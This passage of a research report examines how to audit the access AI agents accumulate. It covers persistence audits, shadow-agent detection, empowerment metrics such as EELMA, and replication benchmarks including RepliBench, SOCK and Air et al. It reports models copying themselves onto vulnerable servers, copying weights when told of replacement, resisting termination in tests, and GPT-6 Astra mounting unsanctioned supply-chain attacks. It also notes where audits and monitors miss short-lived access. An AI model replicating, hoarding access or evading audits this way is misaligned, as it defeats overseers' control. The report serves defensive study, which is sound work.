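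The percentages are scores, not the share of persistence mechanisms that the agents found. The scoring formula doesn't deduct points for reporting a harmless job as malicious, though such false alarms would matter on a company server with hundreds of legitimate jobs. The agents saw only a disk, so the test provides little evidence about how well they would find a token in a cloud provider's records or a currently open connection. Stronger models released since July may do better.

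The attackers in SecRespond disguised some of what they left behind. The maintenance agent's job would be easier to find, because it is in the ordinary list under the agent's own account, but harder to recognise as surplus, because nothing about it is malicious.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports an 11 March audit of nine machines that ran AI agents for healthcare work. Six machines had no findings above low severity, and the other three had eight between them. Four were serious: a start-up file containing 12 credentials, another containing a cloud key, and two configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The operators fixed these, but four lesser findings about scattered settings files were still open when the paper appeared.

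The auditor was itself an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines, which is more access than any agent it examined needed. The operators limited its account to managing the machines and recorded its actions in logs it could not change or delete.

### Finding the agents in the first place

An auditor cannot list an agent's holdings without knowing that the agent exists, and employees sometimes run agents that their company has not approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, an open-source program that searches Windows computers for such agents. It looks for programs that both contact an AI model and run commands. Many programs do one or the other, but a program that does both is probably an agent. The detector also checks installed software, settings and traces of past use against a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services.

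The researchers built 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, and ran them all five times on one computer. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which used the same script as an agent but contacted an ordinary service instead of an AI model. Two simpler detectors that considered only behaviour flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Agent Detector flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and found each of the 12 agents in most of the runs, though it found two of them in only three of the five. With administrator rights, which gave it access to more of the computer, it found 11 of the 12.

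This test favoured the detector. Canale and Soulis had corrected it after seeing earlier results on the same workloads, and they scanned within seconds of each agent starting, whereas a company would scan once an hour. When they scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked intermittently, they detected it 15 times (38%). The test also covered only 12 agents, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 74% to 100%.

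Agent Detector finds agents but doesn't show what they hold. It might put the maintenance agent on the auditor's list, but it would not find the year-long token.

Canale and Soulis also model what happens to the scripts, automations and other items that unapproved agents leave behind:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

X is the number of leftover items in a given month, and A is the number of employees using unapproved agents. Each of these employees adds ρ items a month, and the organisation retires a share δ of all leftover items each month. A share φ of the items are agents or call an AI model, and each of those creates σ more items a month without anyone asking. If σφ is larger than δ, X grows exponentially.

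In the paper's illustration, ρ is 0.5 and σφ is 0.10. If an organisation retires 5% of the items each month, the total keeps growing, but if it retires 15%, the total settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 items per employee. Nobody has measured σ, so the model is not a forecast, but it shows that finding leftovers is useful only if somebody removes them fast enough.

### OpenAI's planned monitoring

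After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced baseline monitoring for all its research environments. It covers identity (which accounts and permissions exist and how they change), network traffic, and the control plane, the part of a platform that administrators use to create and change machines and other resources. OpenAI is also adding sensors to individual machines to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain privileges.

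The plan also includes "deception-based tripwires" but does not describe them. Such a tripwire is generally a decoy that legitimate work has no reason to touch, so any use of it is suspicious. Tripwires could usefully complement a permission review because they do not depend on knowing exactly what a task needs. Automated probes will regularly test whether the controls work, and new tools will let responders stop evaluations by agent type or task.

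Most of this monitoring tracks events, but many of those events are changes in what agents hold. A monitor of identity changes could have reported the two administrator accounts from 26 June within minutes. A daily comparison of the account list would have shown them by the next day, eight days before responders found an unauthorised account. The four monitoring changes in OpenAI's plan do not include a regular inventory of this kind, and the plan contains no estimate of how much of the July activity the new sensors would have detected.

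### What a snapshot leaves out

A daily audit can miss access that lasts an hour. If the timing of the access is unrelated to the audit, the chance of catching it is its lifetime divided by the interval between audits, here 1/24 or about 4%. Short-lived credentials, the usual remedy for leftover access, therefore make a snapshot less informative. An expired token can do no further harm, but an agent that can issue itself a new one at any time has lasting access. The auditor should list the right to issue tokens as well as the tokens, because that right lasts all day and a snapshot can catch it.

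Past snapshots of an account's permissions can reveal risks that a single audit would miss. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, considers a service account that today can only read, but whose permissions have repeatedly moved between reading, editing and full ownership. A single audit would rate the account as low-risk, but Parisel would rate it by the highest level in the cycle, because the organisation's routines keep returning it there. In data from a large Azure cloud installation, patterns of this kind recurred across 18 observation periods, and early detection predicted which would persist, with no false positives.

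The prediction is about whether the pattern continues, not whether anyone misuses the access. And an account that must wait for an administrator to restore its ownership can't use that ownership today. Parisel's rating is a good reason to investigate the account's history, but it overstates latent capability unless the account can trigger the change itself.

Shared credentials also make it hard to tell agents apart. An account list would have shown a single entry for the OpenAI agents that shared a credential. Personal agents can be just as hard to distinguish from their users. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that the three command-line agents it examined had no identity of their own and acted with the user's full authority. If such an agent creates a key, the system records the user as its creator. The agents also wrote their own activity logs, in files their tools could change. To determine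 which agent holds what, an auditor needs each agent to have a separate identity and a log it cannot edit.

An account list shows that a password exists, but not how many files contain it or who has read them. Searching the disk, as the healthcare auditors did, finds some copies, but not those on machines the auditor doesn't control. A copy left on a shared server can also give access to a later model that didn't obtain the secret itself, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July. If an auditor suspects copying, replacing the secret is safer than searching for copies.

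### Looking for holdings elsewhere

Some of an agent's holdings are with other organisations, such as the outside storage account in OpenAI's case and the false GitHub identities in AISI's. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people outside the AI companies could use open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, to detect systems operating beyond human control.

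They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 practitioners, including specialists in AI security, digital investigations and weapons non-proliferation. They considered two cases: an agent that escapes and acquires resources, and an agent that an institution deploys legitimately but that goes beyond its intended role. The study rates 12 observable traces. Five of them show the pattern:

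| Trace | Feasibility of monitoring | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, shared by users, of manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies on other infrastructure | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |

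The last of these is closest to an inventory of holdings and is the hardest for an outsider to monitor. Bollinger and colleagues still make it one of their three priorities, along with shared transcripts and signs that a system is concealing the scope of its work. They write that existing public methods can monitor all three without help from AI developers, which is hard to reconcile with their own low rating of this one.

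Transcripts are the best-tested source. The study cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Bollinger and colleagues caution that these are anomalies in what AI systems wrote and did in recorded interactions, not evidence of systems operating independently in the real world. A transcript may show that an agent ignored an instruction but not which keys the agent still has.

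The experts had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the companies that run AI models. An agent that relies on one of the strongest models has to send its requests to one of a few providers, wherever its other resources are. But legitimate software sends so many similar requests that only unusual volume or timing stands out. The traffic also shows only that an agent is running, without revealing what it can reach. For agents inside a company's own cloud systems, the outside view is "almost entirely opaque", according to the study. The maintenance agent would be in this group.

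Bollinger and colleagues published the study on 23 June, before the Hugging Face breach was public, and had no confirmed incident on which to test their ideas. The later incidents only partly support those ideas. The agent in AISI's exercise left public messages on GitHub, which fits the study's trace for code repositories. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its own systems, which outside observers could not see. Bollinger and colleagues also recommend formal data-sharing between infrastructure providers and independent monitors. For an agent's holdings, this is probably the more useful proposal, because a cloud provider can see which machines an account has rented and switch them off.

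## Measuring how much a new holding adds

An inventory of the maintenance agent's holdings would list the token and the rented machine without showing which matters more. An auditor can judge four items by eye, but OpenAI's responders had to deal with hundreds on 20 July.

Empowerment is one published way to measure how much each holding adds, which an attack graph doesn't do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general measure of how much an agent can influence what it later perceives, with animals and simulated creatures in mind. Things as different as sugar near a bacterium, status in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all bring more options. Empowerment doesn't involve objectives, unlike the power-seeking theorems, which average over the objectives an agent might have.

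### Counting what an agent could bring about

The number of actions open to an agent is a poor measure of its control, because many actions lead to the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore use mutual information (a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits):

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The maximum covers every possible way of choosing the actions, so empowerment doesn't depend on which ones the agent would actually choose. If the agent's actions don't affect what it later senses, its empowerment is zero.

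When every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to counting, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a later introduction that is also titled *Empowerment*:

Empowerment = log₂ N

An agent that can reliably reach N different results has log₂ N bits of empowerment. It has 1 bit if it can leave a system in either of two states, and 3 bits if it can choose among eight, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Empowerment is lower when control is unreliable, so an agent that chooses between two states but gets the wrong one 10% of the time has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

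Salge and colleagues illustrate the counting with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay still. Over two steps it has 25 sequences of actions, but in open space these lead to only 13 different squares, or 3.7 bits. Walls reduce the number of squares it can reach because some steps have no effect.

A holding's contribution is the difference between the agent's empowerment with it and without it. For example, suppose an agent needs both a token and an outside connection to copy a backup to another machine, and the only result of interest is whether the copy arrives. Either one alone gives 0 bits, but together they give 1 bit, so whichever the agent gets second contributes the whole bit. A holding's contribution therefore depends on what else the agent already has. An auditor could bring the total back to zero by removing either the token or the connection.

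Empowerment also depends on the number of steps it is measured over. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explain that it covers only what the agent can reach within the chosen period, and that it jumps when a longer period makes new options available. A job that runs at night adds nothing over the next hour but may add a good deal over the next day. Over that same day, a token valid for a year counts no more than one valid for a day.

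The original definition is also awkward for security work because influence counts only if the agent can perceive it. A neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never notices the effect gets no empowerment from it. By the same rule, an agent would get none from sending files to a machine whose contents it could never check.

### Why more bits need not mean more danger

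Empowerment counts how many different results an agent can bring about and gives them all the same weight. An agent that can write a 1,000-byte file can produce any of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different files, so that ability counts as 8,000 bits of empowerment. Being able to either delete a company's only backups or leave them alone counts as 1 bit.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct such a case in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. An AI assistant can either give a person control over seven switches that serve none of the person's four possible goals, or let the person pursue the goals. Over three steps, controlling the switches provides 9 bits of empowerment, while pursuing the goals provides only 3.7. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches and leave the person unable to achieve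 any of the goals.

Anyone who applies empowerment to an agent's holdings must first decide which results count as different. If every version of every file counts, access to payroll records barely changes the total. Counting only a short list of serious outcomes makes the number more useful, but it then depends largely on the judgement of whoever chose them.

### Estimating influence from recorded text

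Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) brought the idea to language-model agents in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. Their method, EELMA, estimates *effective empowerment*. The term comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, in which Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained AI assistants to increase a person's influence over a shared environment. Effective empowerment replaces the best possible choice of actions with the choices the agent actually makes:

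Effective empowerment = average of log₂ [P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) / P(*s*′ | *s*)]

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action the agent takes, and *s*′ is the state a random number of steps later, usually soon but occasionally much later. The fraction divides the probability of *s*′ given *s* and *a* by its probability given only *s* and the agent's usual behaviour. An action that makes *s*′ twice as likely as usual contributes 1 bit, and one that doesn't change its probability contributes 0 bits. Song and colleagues define the states as the true states of the environment, so influence that the agent doesn't notice can count.

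In most text environments nobody knows these probabilities. Counting how often one state follows another doesn't work well either, because the same state can appear in many different wordings. EELMA first uses a language model to convert each observation, action and later observation into a list of numbers, much as the bounded memory in CSTM-Bench does with messages. Two small neural networks, φ and ψ, then learn to pick out the later observation that really followed from a set that also contains observations from other runs. They learn to do this both with and without information about the action. The estimate is the difference between the two matching scores:

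Estimate = average of [φ(*o*, *a*) · ψ(*o*′) − φ(*o*) · ψ(*o*′)]

Here *o* and *o*′ are the current and later observations, and each product is higher when its two sides match better. If knowing the action makes the right future easier to pick out, the action had some influence. EELMA receives no information about the goal or whether the agent succeeded, but it needs many recorded runs to learn from, 800 or more in the tests on games.

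The researchers checked EELMA on two text-based games simple enough for direct calculation: a small grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks, which has 81 possible arrangements. The state-by-state rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. As common sense would suggest, an agent scored very low when shut in between immovable boxes, higher when it had an open route, and highest when it could push the boxes aside.

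The researchers then had a language model reword the descriptions of the states. On the grid, EELMA's typical error stayed at about 0.05 bits, while direct counting was off by 0.30 bits. The results for the puzzle are difficult to reconcile. The main text gives a typical error of 0.13 bits, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits after rewording, compared with a directly calculated 0.295. The appendix estimate would be a serious underestimate. Real logs vary in wording at least as much as these games.

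Asking a language model to estimate empowerment directly worked much worse. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition of empowerment, statistics from the games and strict scoring rules, but its scores were 10 to 25 times too high. It tended to count variety in outcomes as control over them. Judge models can also report power-seeking where there was none. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in frontier models, human reviewers disagreed with the judge model on 11 of the 51 cases it had flagged.

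### The login experiment

The EELMA experiment closest to a build-up of access used WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents. WebArena normally logs the agent in to the administration pages of an online shop. The researchers removed this automatic login, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in before it could start its task. The paper describes that page as hidden, although the standard instructions it reproduces give the page's address.

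GPT-4o logged in in 137 of 182 runs (75%) when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory it failed in all 20 runs, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 runs even with the memory. These are old models, and current agents would find the login easy. The experiment is still useful for testing the measure, because it includes both a clear gain in access and many failed attempts.

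EELMA gave higher scores to the entries that worked. After averaging within each run, so that runs with many attempts did not dominate, valid login entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094. The difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). The table gives the averages over individual entries, with the number of entries in brackets:

| What the agent typed | Valid | Invalid | *p* |
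|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458) | 0.170 bits (22) | 0.32 |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244) | −0.152 bits (265) | < 0.001 |
| Either | 0.365 bits (702) | −0.127 bits (287) | < 0.001 |

EELMA's estimate can be negative even though true empowerment can't, since knowing an action can't on average increase uncertainty about what follows. This happens because the networks learn the ratio of probabilities from a limited sample, and when they estimate it below 1, its logarithm is negative. The negative scores therefore mean that the estimate was too low, not that a wrong password reduced the agent's control. Comparing scores is more informative than looking at each one separately.

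The difference between valid and invalid usernames was not significant. Song and colleagues suggest this is because a valid username gives no access without the right password. It is probably also because there were only 22 invalid usernames, too few to show anything but a very large difference.

However, that explanation doesn't account for why valid usernames scored about twice as high as valid passwords, although the password is what completes the login. Passwords may score lower because EELMA compares each action with what was already likely at that point. An agent that has just typed the right username will often log in next, so the password adds less new information. Whatever the cause, a monitor that looked for the highest-scoring action would tend to flag the username. Even invalid usernames scored nearly as high on average as valid passwords, so a single threshold would probably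 separate the two groups poorly. The study compares averages and does not report how many logins a threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

The summary for general readers on ICML's website says the method highlights moments when an agent gains "unexpected access or influence". The experiment gives better evidence that the method detects new access than that it detects unexpected access, because the task required the login and the agent used credentials mentioned in its instructions. A rise in the score shows that an action opened up more of the environment, but the auditor still has to compare the new access with what the task needs.

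### Other reasons for a high score

Song and colleagues propose EELMA mainly as a way to estimate how capable an agent is without writing a test for every skill. On three of the four WebArena sites they used, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to do better on the tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

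On the site that imitates Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B did badly at its tasks but scored about as high as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test environment for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. The wide range of new pages it saw there raised its score without helping it finish any tasks. The score is therefore a poor guide to skill, but a high score is appropriate when monitoring for a build-up of access, because the agent reached the open internet from a test environment. The researchers attribute the behaviour to confusion between the copy and the real site, but a security team would want to know about it even if it was accidental.

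Some high scores were less useful because they came from varied error messages. In τ-bench, a simulation of customer service work, the researchers tested Qwen models of three sizes. On airline tasks, performance and effective empowerment both rose with size, with empowerment going from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, effective empowerment fell with size. All three models failed at least 93% of the time, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid tool calls. Each kind of invalid call produced its own error message, so the agent's action predicted well what it would see next. EELMA measured this as influence, even though the agents had gained no access to anything.

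A monitor built on this score could therefore flag an agent that is merely failing in many different ways. The study also acknowledges that empowerment misses indirect influence over what other agents believe and do. That would be a substantial gap in a case like the Hugging Face incident, where some agents directed others.

### A key held in reserve

For build-up, the most important question is how a measure treats access that an agent has but doesn't use. Classical empowerment deliberately counts this access. Salge and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, even with no bottle to open. The 2008 paper by Klyubin and colleagues compares the calculation to removing whatever controls the agent and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Effective empowerment also takes account of how the agent behaves. Myers and colleagues chose it partly because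 they only had recordings of what people and assistants actually did, which is also the kind of data a company has.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. A program runs every night and can either leave the backups alone or copy them to an outside machine, with complete reliability in both cases. Classical empowerment is 1 bit throughout, but effective empowerment depends on how often the program makes the copy:

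| How often the program copies the backups | Classical empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all nights | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One night in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| One night in a hundred | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Never | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Every night | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The maintenance agent's leftover access is in the fourth row, so a measure based on the agent's behaviour gives it no weight.

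The zero in the last row may be more surprising, since a program that copies the backups every night does real harm. It scores zero because anyone who knows that it is night already knows what the program will do, so learning which action it took adds no information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an agent pursuing a known goal without any randomness generates zero bits of this kind of influence, however much it changes the world.

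They also prove that realised influence can never exceed capacity, the classical measure, and they call the difference between the two the *capacity margin*. An unused key adds only to this margin. In their simulations of 50,000 random situations, the margin was small: realised influence averaged 85% of capacity. But every possible outcome in those simulations was also a possible goal, so no option was one that only an agent with an unusual aim would use. The simulations therefore differ greatly from the situation of an agent with leftover access after a routine task.

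Effective empowerment can still make the first use of a key stand out. If the program copies the backups once in a hundred nights, that action scores about 6.6 bits, even though the average is only 0.08. But by then the data has left the company, and EELMA would have no examples to learn from if no recorded run had included such a copy. In practice, the method is closer to action-level monitoring than to an audit. The login experiment has the same limitation, because GPT-4o held the password from the moment it read the page, but the published scores are for typing it in.

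Classical empowerment would count the key as soon as the agent obtained it, but it is much harder to calculate for a real company. The calculation requires the effects of every action the agent could take, including actions it has never tried. Song and colleagues calculated classical empowerment only for their games. The 2008 paper by Klyubin and colleagues describes two ways to find these effects: try actions at random and record the results, or work from a full model of the system. Random actions with an administrator credential could cause the damage the company wants to avoid. A model is safer, but like an attack graph it includes only known routes, and the number of action sequences grows very quickly. Five possible actions over 20 steps give about 95 trillion sequences.

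The model also has to describe the control an agent could have in principle, not just the control it believes it has. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the first objective empowerment and the second subjective empowerment. For OpenAI's agents of 19 July, objective empowerment rose as soon as they could read the leftover key material, but subjective empowerment would have risen only once they found the files and understood their use. Latent capability corresponds to objective empowerment, so a monitor that relied on the agent's own account of its options would underestimate it.

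Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with *individual power*, which measures how likely a person would be to achieve each goal on a list if they tried. The person doesn't have to be pursuing these goals, so the measure includes options held in reserve, but it doesn't give weight to every trivial difference. In the example of the seven switches, individual power is higher with the assistant that lets the person reach the four goals.

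The paper studies the power that people keep when an AI system assists them, and does not test its measure on what AI agents hold. The measure requires a model of how the person would pursue each goal, and a different list of goals gives different numbers. An outcome that nobody thought to list doesn't count.

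## What evaluations of autonomous replication show

Measuring how much a holding contributes to a harmful outcome requires choosing that outcome first. Researchers who test *autonomous replication* start from one in which an AI system obtains resources, runs copies of itself on them and keeps the copies running without human help. To build a test, they list what an agent would need at each stage. An auditor can use this list even for an agent that never tries to copy itself, because spare machines and lasting access are useful for many other harmful purposes.

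### From one outcome to a list of holdings

RepliBench, the benchmark behind the replication results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), covers four parts: obtaining a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, running a copy on it, and keeping the copy running. Money belongs with computing power, since an agent usually has to pay for machines. Each part needs different holdings, and the maintenance agent happens to have some of them:

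| Part | Holdings it needs | What the maintenance agent has on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | A funded account with a cloud company, or control of someone else's machine | The rented machine, at the company's expense |
| Model weights | Permission to read the model's files | Nothing |
| Running a copy | A machine with enough memory, and permission to install software on it | Possibly the rented machine |
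| Keeping it running | Persistence mechanisms, spare accounts and a continuing way to pay | The nightly job |

The agent lacks its model's weights, so it couldn't start an independent copy of itself. If the company also asked it to look after the server that runs the model, that ordinary permission would give it access to them.

An agent built on a commercial model can copy itself without the model's weights, as long as the copy can send requests to the model's developer and has a working key for that service. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a conceptual paper about agents that fund and maintain themselves, lists the keys, policies and memory that such an agent would have to transfer to each new machine. The agent would also need access to a cloud provider's API to create the machine. An auditor would already be looking for most of these.

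### AISI's results up to 2025

RepliBench has 20 tasks, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to replicate onto the machines and keep their access. For an agent that can rent a server but can't set up anything lasting on it, a persistence mechanism that someone else has left running is more useful than another server.

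The 60% figure is an average over separate tasks, but a replicating agent would have to complete the parts in sequence. If an agent succeeded 60% of the time at each of four parts, independently, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. If it instead succeeded 90% of the time at two parts and 30% at the other two, the average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four in only 7% of attempts.

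Some RepliBench results also use a more generous measure, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded 50% by this measure on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the attempts are independent, a 50% chance over ten attempts requires a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. That may be enough for an agent that can keep trying, though a defender could notice any of the failed attempts.

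AISI cautions that its tasks are simplified and that in the real world an agent would also have to remain undetected throughout. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to. AISI also does not always give models as much computing time as they could use, so its scores may underestimate their best performance. In 2026 AISI reported that raising such limits changes which tasks agents can solve. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 contains no newer replication scores.

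### SOCK

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with five tasks, each in an isolated test environment. It concentrates on the parts of autonomous replication on which the models AISI tested did worst. It leaves out money and computing power because these are difficult to simulate.

| Task | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Copy its own code within the folder where it is working |
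| 2 | Start a new program on the same machine |
| 3 | Start a hidden background program that keeps running after the original action ends |
| 4 | Set up a scheduled job that restarts the agent or a harmless script |
| 5 | Copy its code to a neighbouring test environment |

In SOCK, Raizada and colleagues define two scales from 0 to 5, one for replication and one for persistence. The tasks only go up to level 2 on each. At the higher levels, a system would spread across remote machines or survive deep inside an operating system or the hardware.

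Eight models succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task (65%). Models of that generation could therefore manage simple forms of copying and persistence, but the tasks are so basic that passing them is weak evidence of danger. Task 4 closely resembles the maintenance agent's nightly job.

SOCK also gives each task a score out of 100:

R = 100 × *g* × *D* × *V* × *S* × *I* × e^(−P)

The first factor, *g*, is 1 if the agent succeeds. If the agent fails, *g* depends on how far it got and is at most 0.5. *D* rises with replication depth, *V* with speed, *S* with stealth, and *I* with ratings for reasoning, tool use and recovery from errors. *P* rises with the use of processors, memory, disk and network, and a higher *P* lowers the score. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its five task scores, so one very low task score can pull it down.

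| Model | Overall score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.76 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.76 | 5 of 5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 45.93 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.81 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.81 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 32.52 | 2 of 5 |
| Grok 4 | 7.76 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.58 | 5 of 5 |

Raizada and colleagues conclude that efficiency matters more than the number of tasks passed, but the scores don't support this very well. With a depth of 0, *D* is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 0.5276. If every other factor has its best possible value, a model that passes all five tasks scores 52.76. With maximum partial credit for the tasks it doesn't pass, a model that passes four scores 45.93 and one that passes two scores 34.81. Each of the top five models has one of these three scores, to two decimal places.

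A perfect speed factor would require the agent to finish in no time, and a perfect resource factor would require it to use nothing. The software probably did not record speed, stealth and resource use properly for these runs. The formula also can't give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 52.76, because a model that failed three tasks, as it did, can score at most about 51, even at the suite's maximum depth of one. The number of tasks passed is therefore more informative than the ranking.

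### From separate tasks to working copies

In May 2026, Air and colleagues published a test of the whole sequence. They told an agent to take over a vulnerable server on an isolated network and install a working AI model there, with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

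The paper leaves refusals out of its success rates. The last column below counts them as failures:

| Model | Released | Runs refused | Working copy, without refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
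| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (95% confidence interval about 65% to 90%), so the improvement over Opus 4 is far too large to be chance. AISI's 2025 finding that the best models struggle to replicate onto new machines is therefore out of date, at least for undefended machines. The finding that they struggle to keep their access may be out of date too, but this test doesn't show that, because a copy that ran for only a minute counted as a success.

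Some models still failed more often at the later stages. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but located the model files in only 26% and produced a working copy in 19%. Qwen3.6-27B did better despite being smaller, and needed only one graphics processor.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 9% of the time at the second machine and 6% at the third. With one attempt per machine, the chance of three successes in a row would be about one in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). But in a separate demonstration, after a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine. At that pace, and with enough easy targets, a chain could add about 27 machines between daily audits.

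Each target had one fairly easy weakness and no defences, and already had the hardware to run a model. The agents didn't have to earn money or open a cloud account. The test therefore provides little evidence about the part that AISI's models did best, and none about well-defended servers.

However, the models tested are no longer the strongest. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. So the 33% for GPT-5.4 is probably a poor guide to what OpenAI's newer models could do.

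*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, nevertheless describes the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It draws on two studies from 2025, counting the RepliBench paper as weak evidence against the ability to replicate and a study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for it. Air and colleagues' results make the case against the ability hard to maintain. The review is still right that neither of its two studies showed sustained replication past realistic obstacles. The 2026 chain, which the researchers ended after three copies, did not show it either.

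### Whether agents do it unasked

All these results concern what models can do when told to. AISI reported in December 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Two earlier experiments that Air and colleagues cite seem to contradict this. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when told they would be replaced. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues (in a different paper from *AGATE*) found that over half the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines.

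The conflict is smaller than it looks, because both experiments made copying useful to the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests built on the same idea, one in which the agent has to balance demand across servers and another in which it faces termination. Starting another copy of a busy service is a normal way to balance demand, so the first test needs a clear limit on copying before anyone can call an extra copy unauthorised.

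*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with self-spreading agents on a contained test network. The agents copied themselves between machines for days without human help. The researchers had built them to spread, so the results are evidence only that agents can do this.

More is known about whether agents gather outside access without being asked. After the July incident in its own tests, AISI built an evaluation around *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people use. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave models a difficult hacking exercise and a list of systems they were allowed to target. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The agent appeared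 to have internet access, but another AI model simulated everything it encountered there, including the people.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, planned five runs of each, and recorded the furthest stage the agent reached. The first stages, looking into an outside project and preparing an attack, affected nobody outside the exercise. The later stages were creating a false identity, influencing the person who reviews the project's code, and delivering malicious code. GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create an account, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

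These are not rates to expect in ordinary use, because Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and switched off OpenAI's filters, which would probably have blocked much of it. Astra also often raised the possibility that its surroundings were not real, and sometimes cited this as a reason to go ahead. The researchers can't say how much of the increase between models this explains. Astra's grounds for suspicion were not always sound. It once called a file's fingerprint fake for having 63 characters, when it had 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

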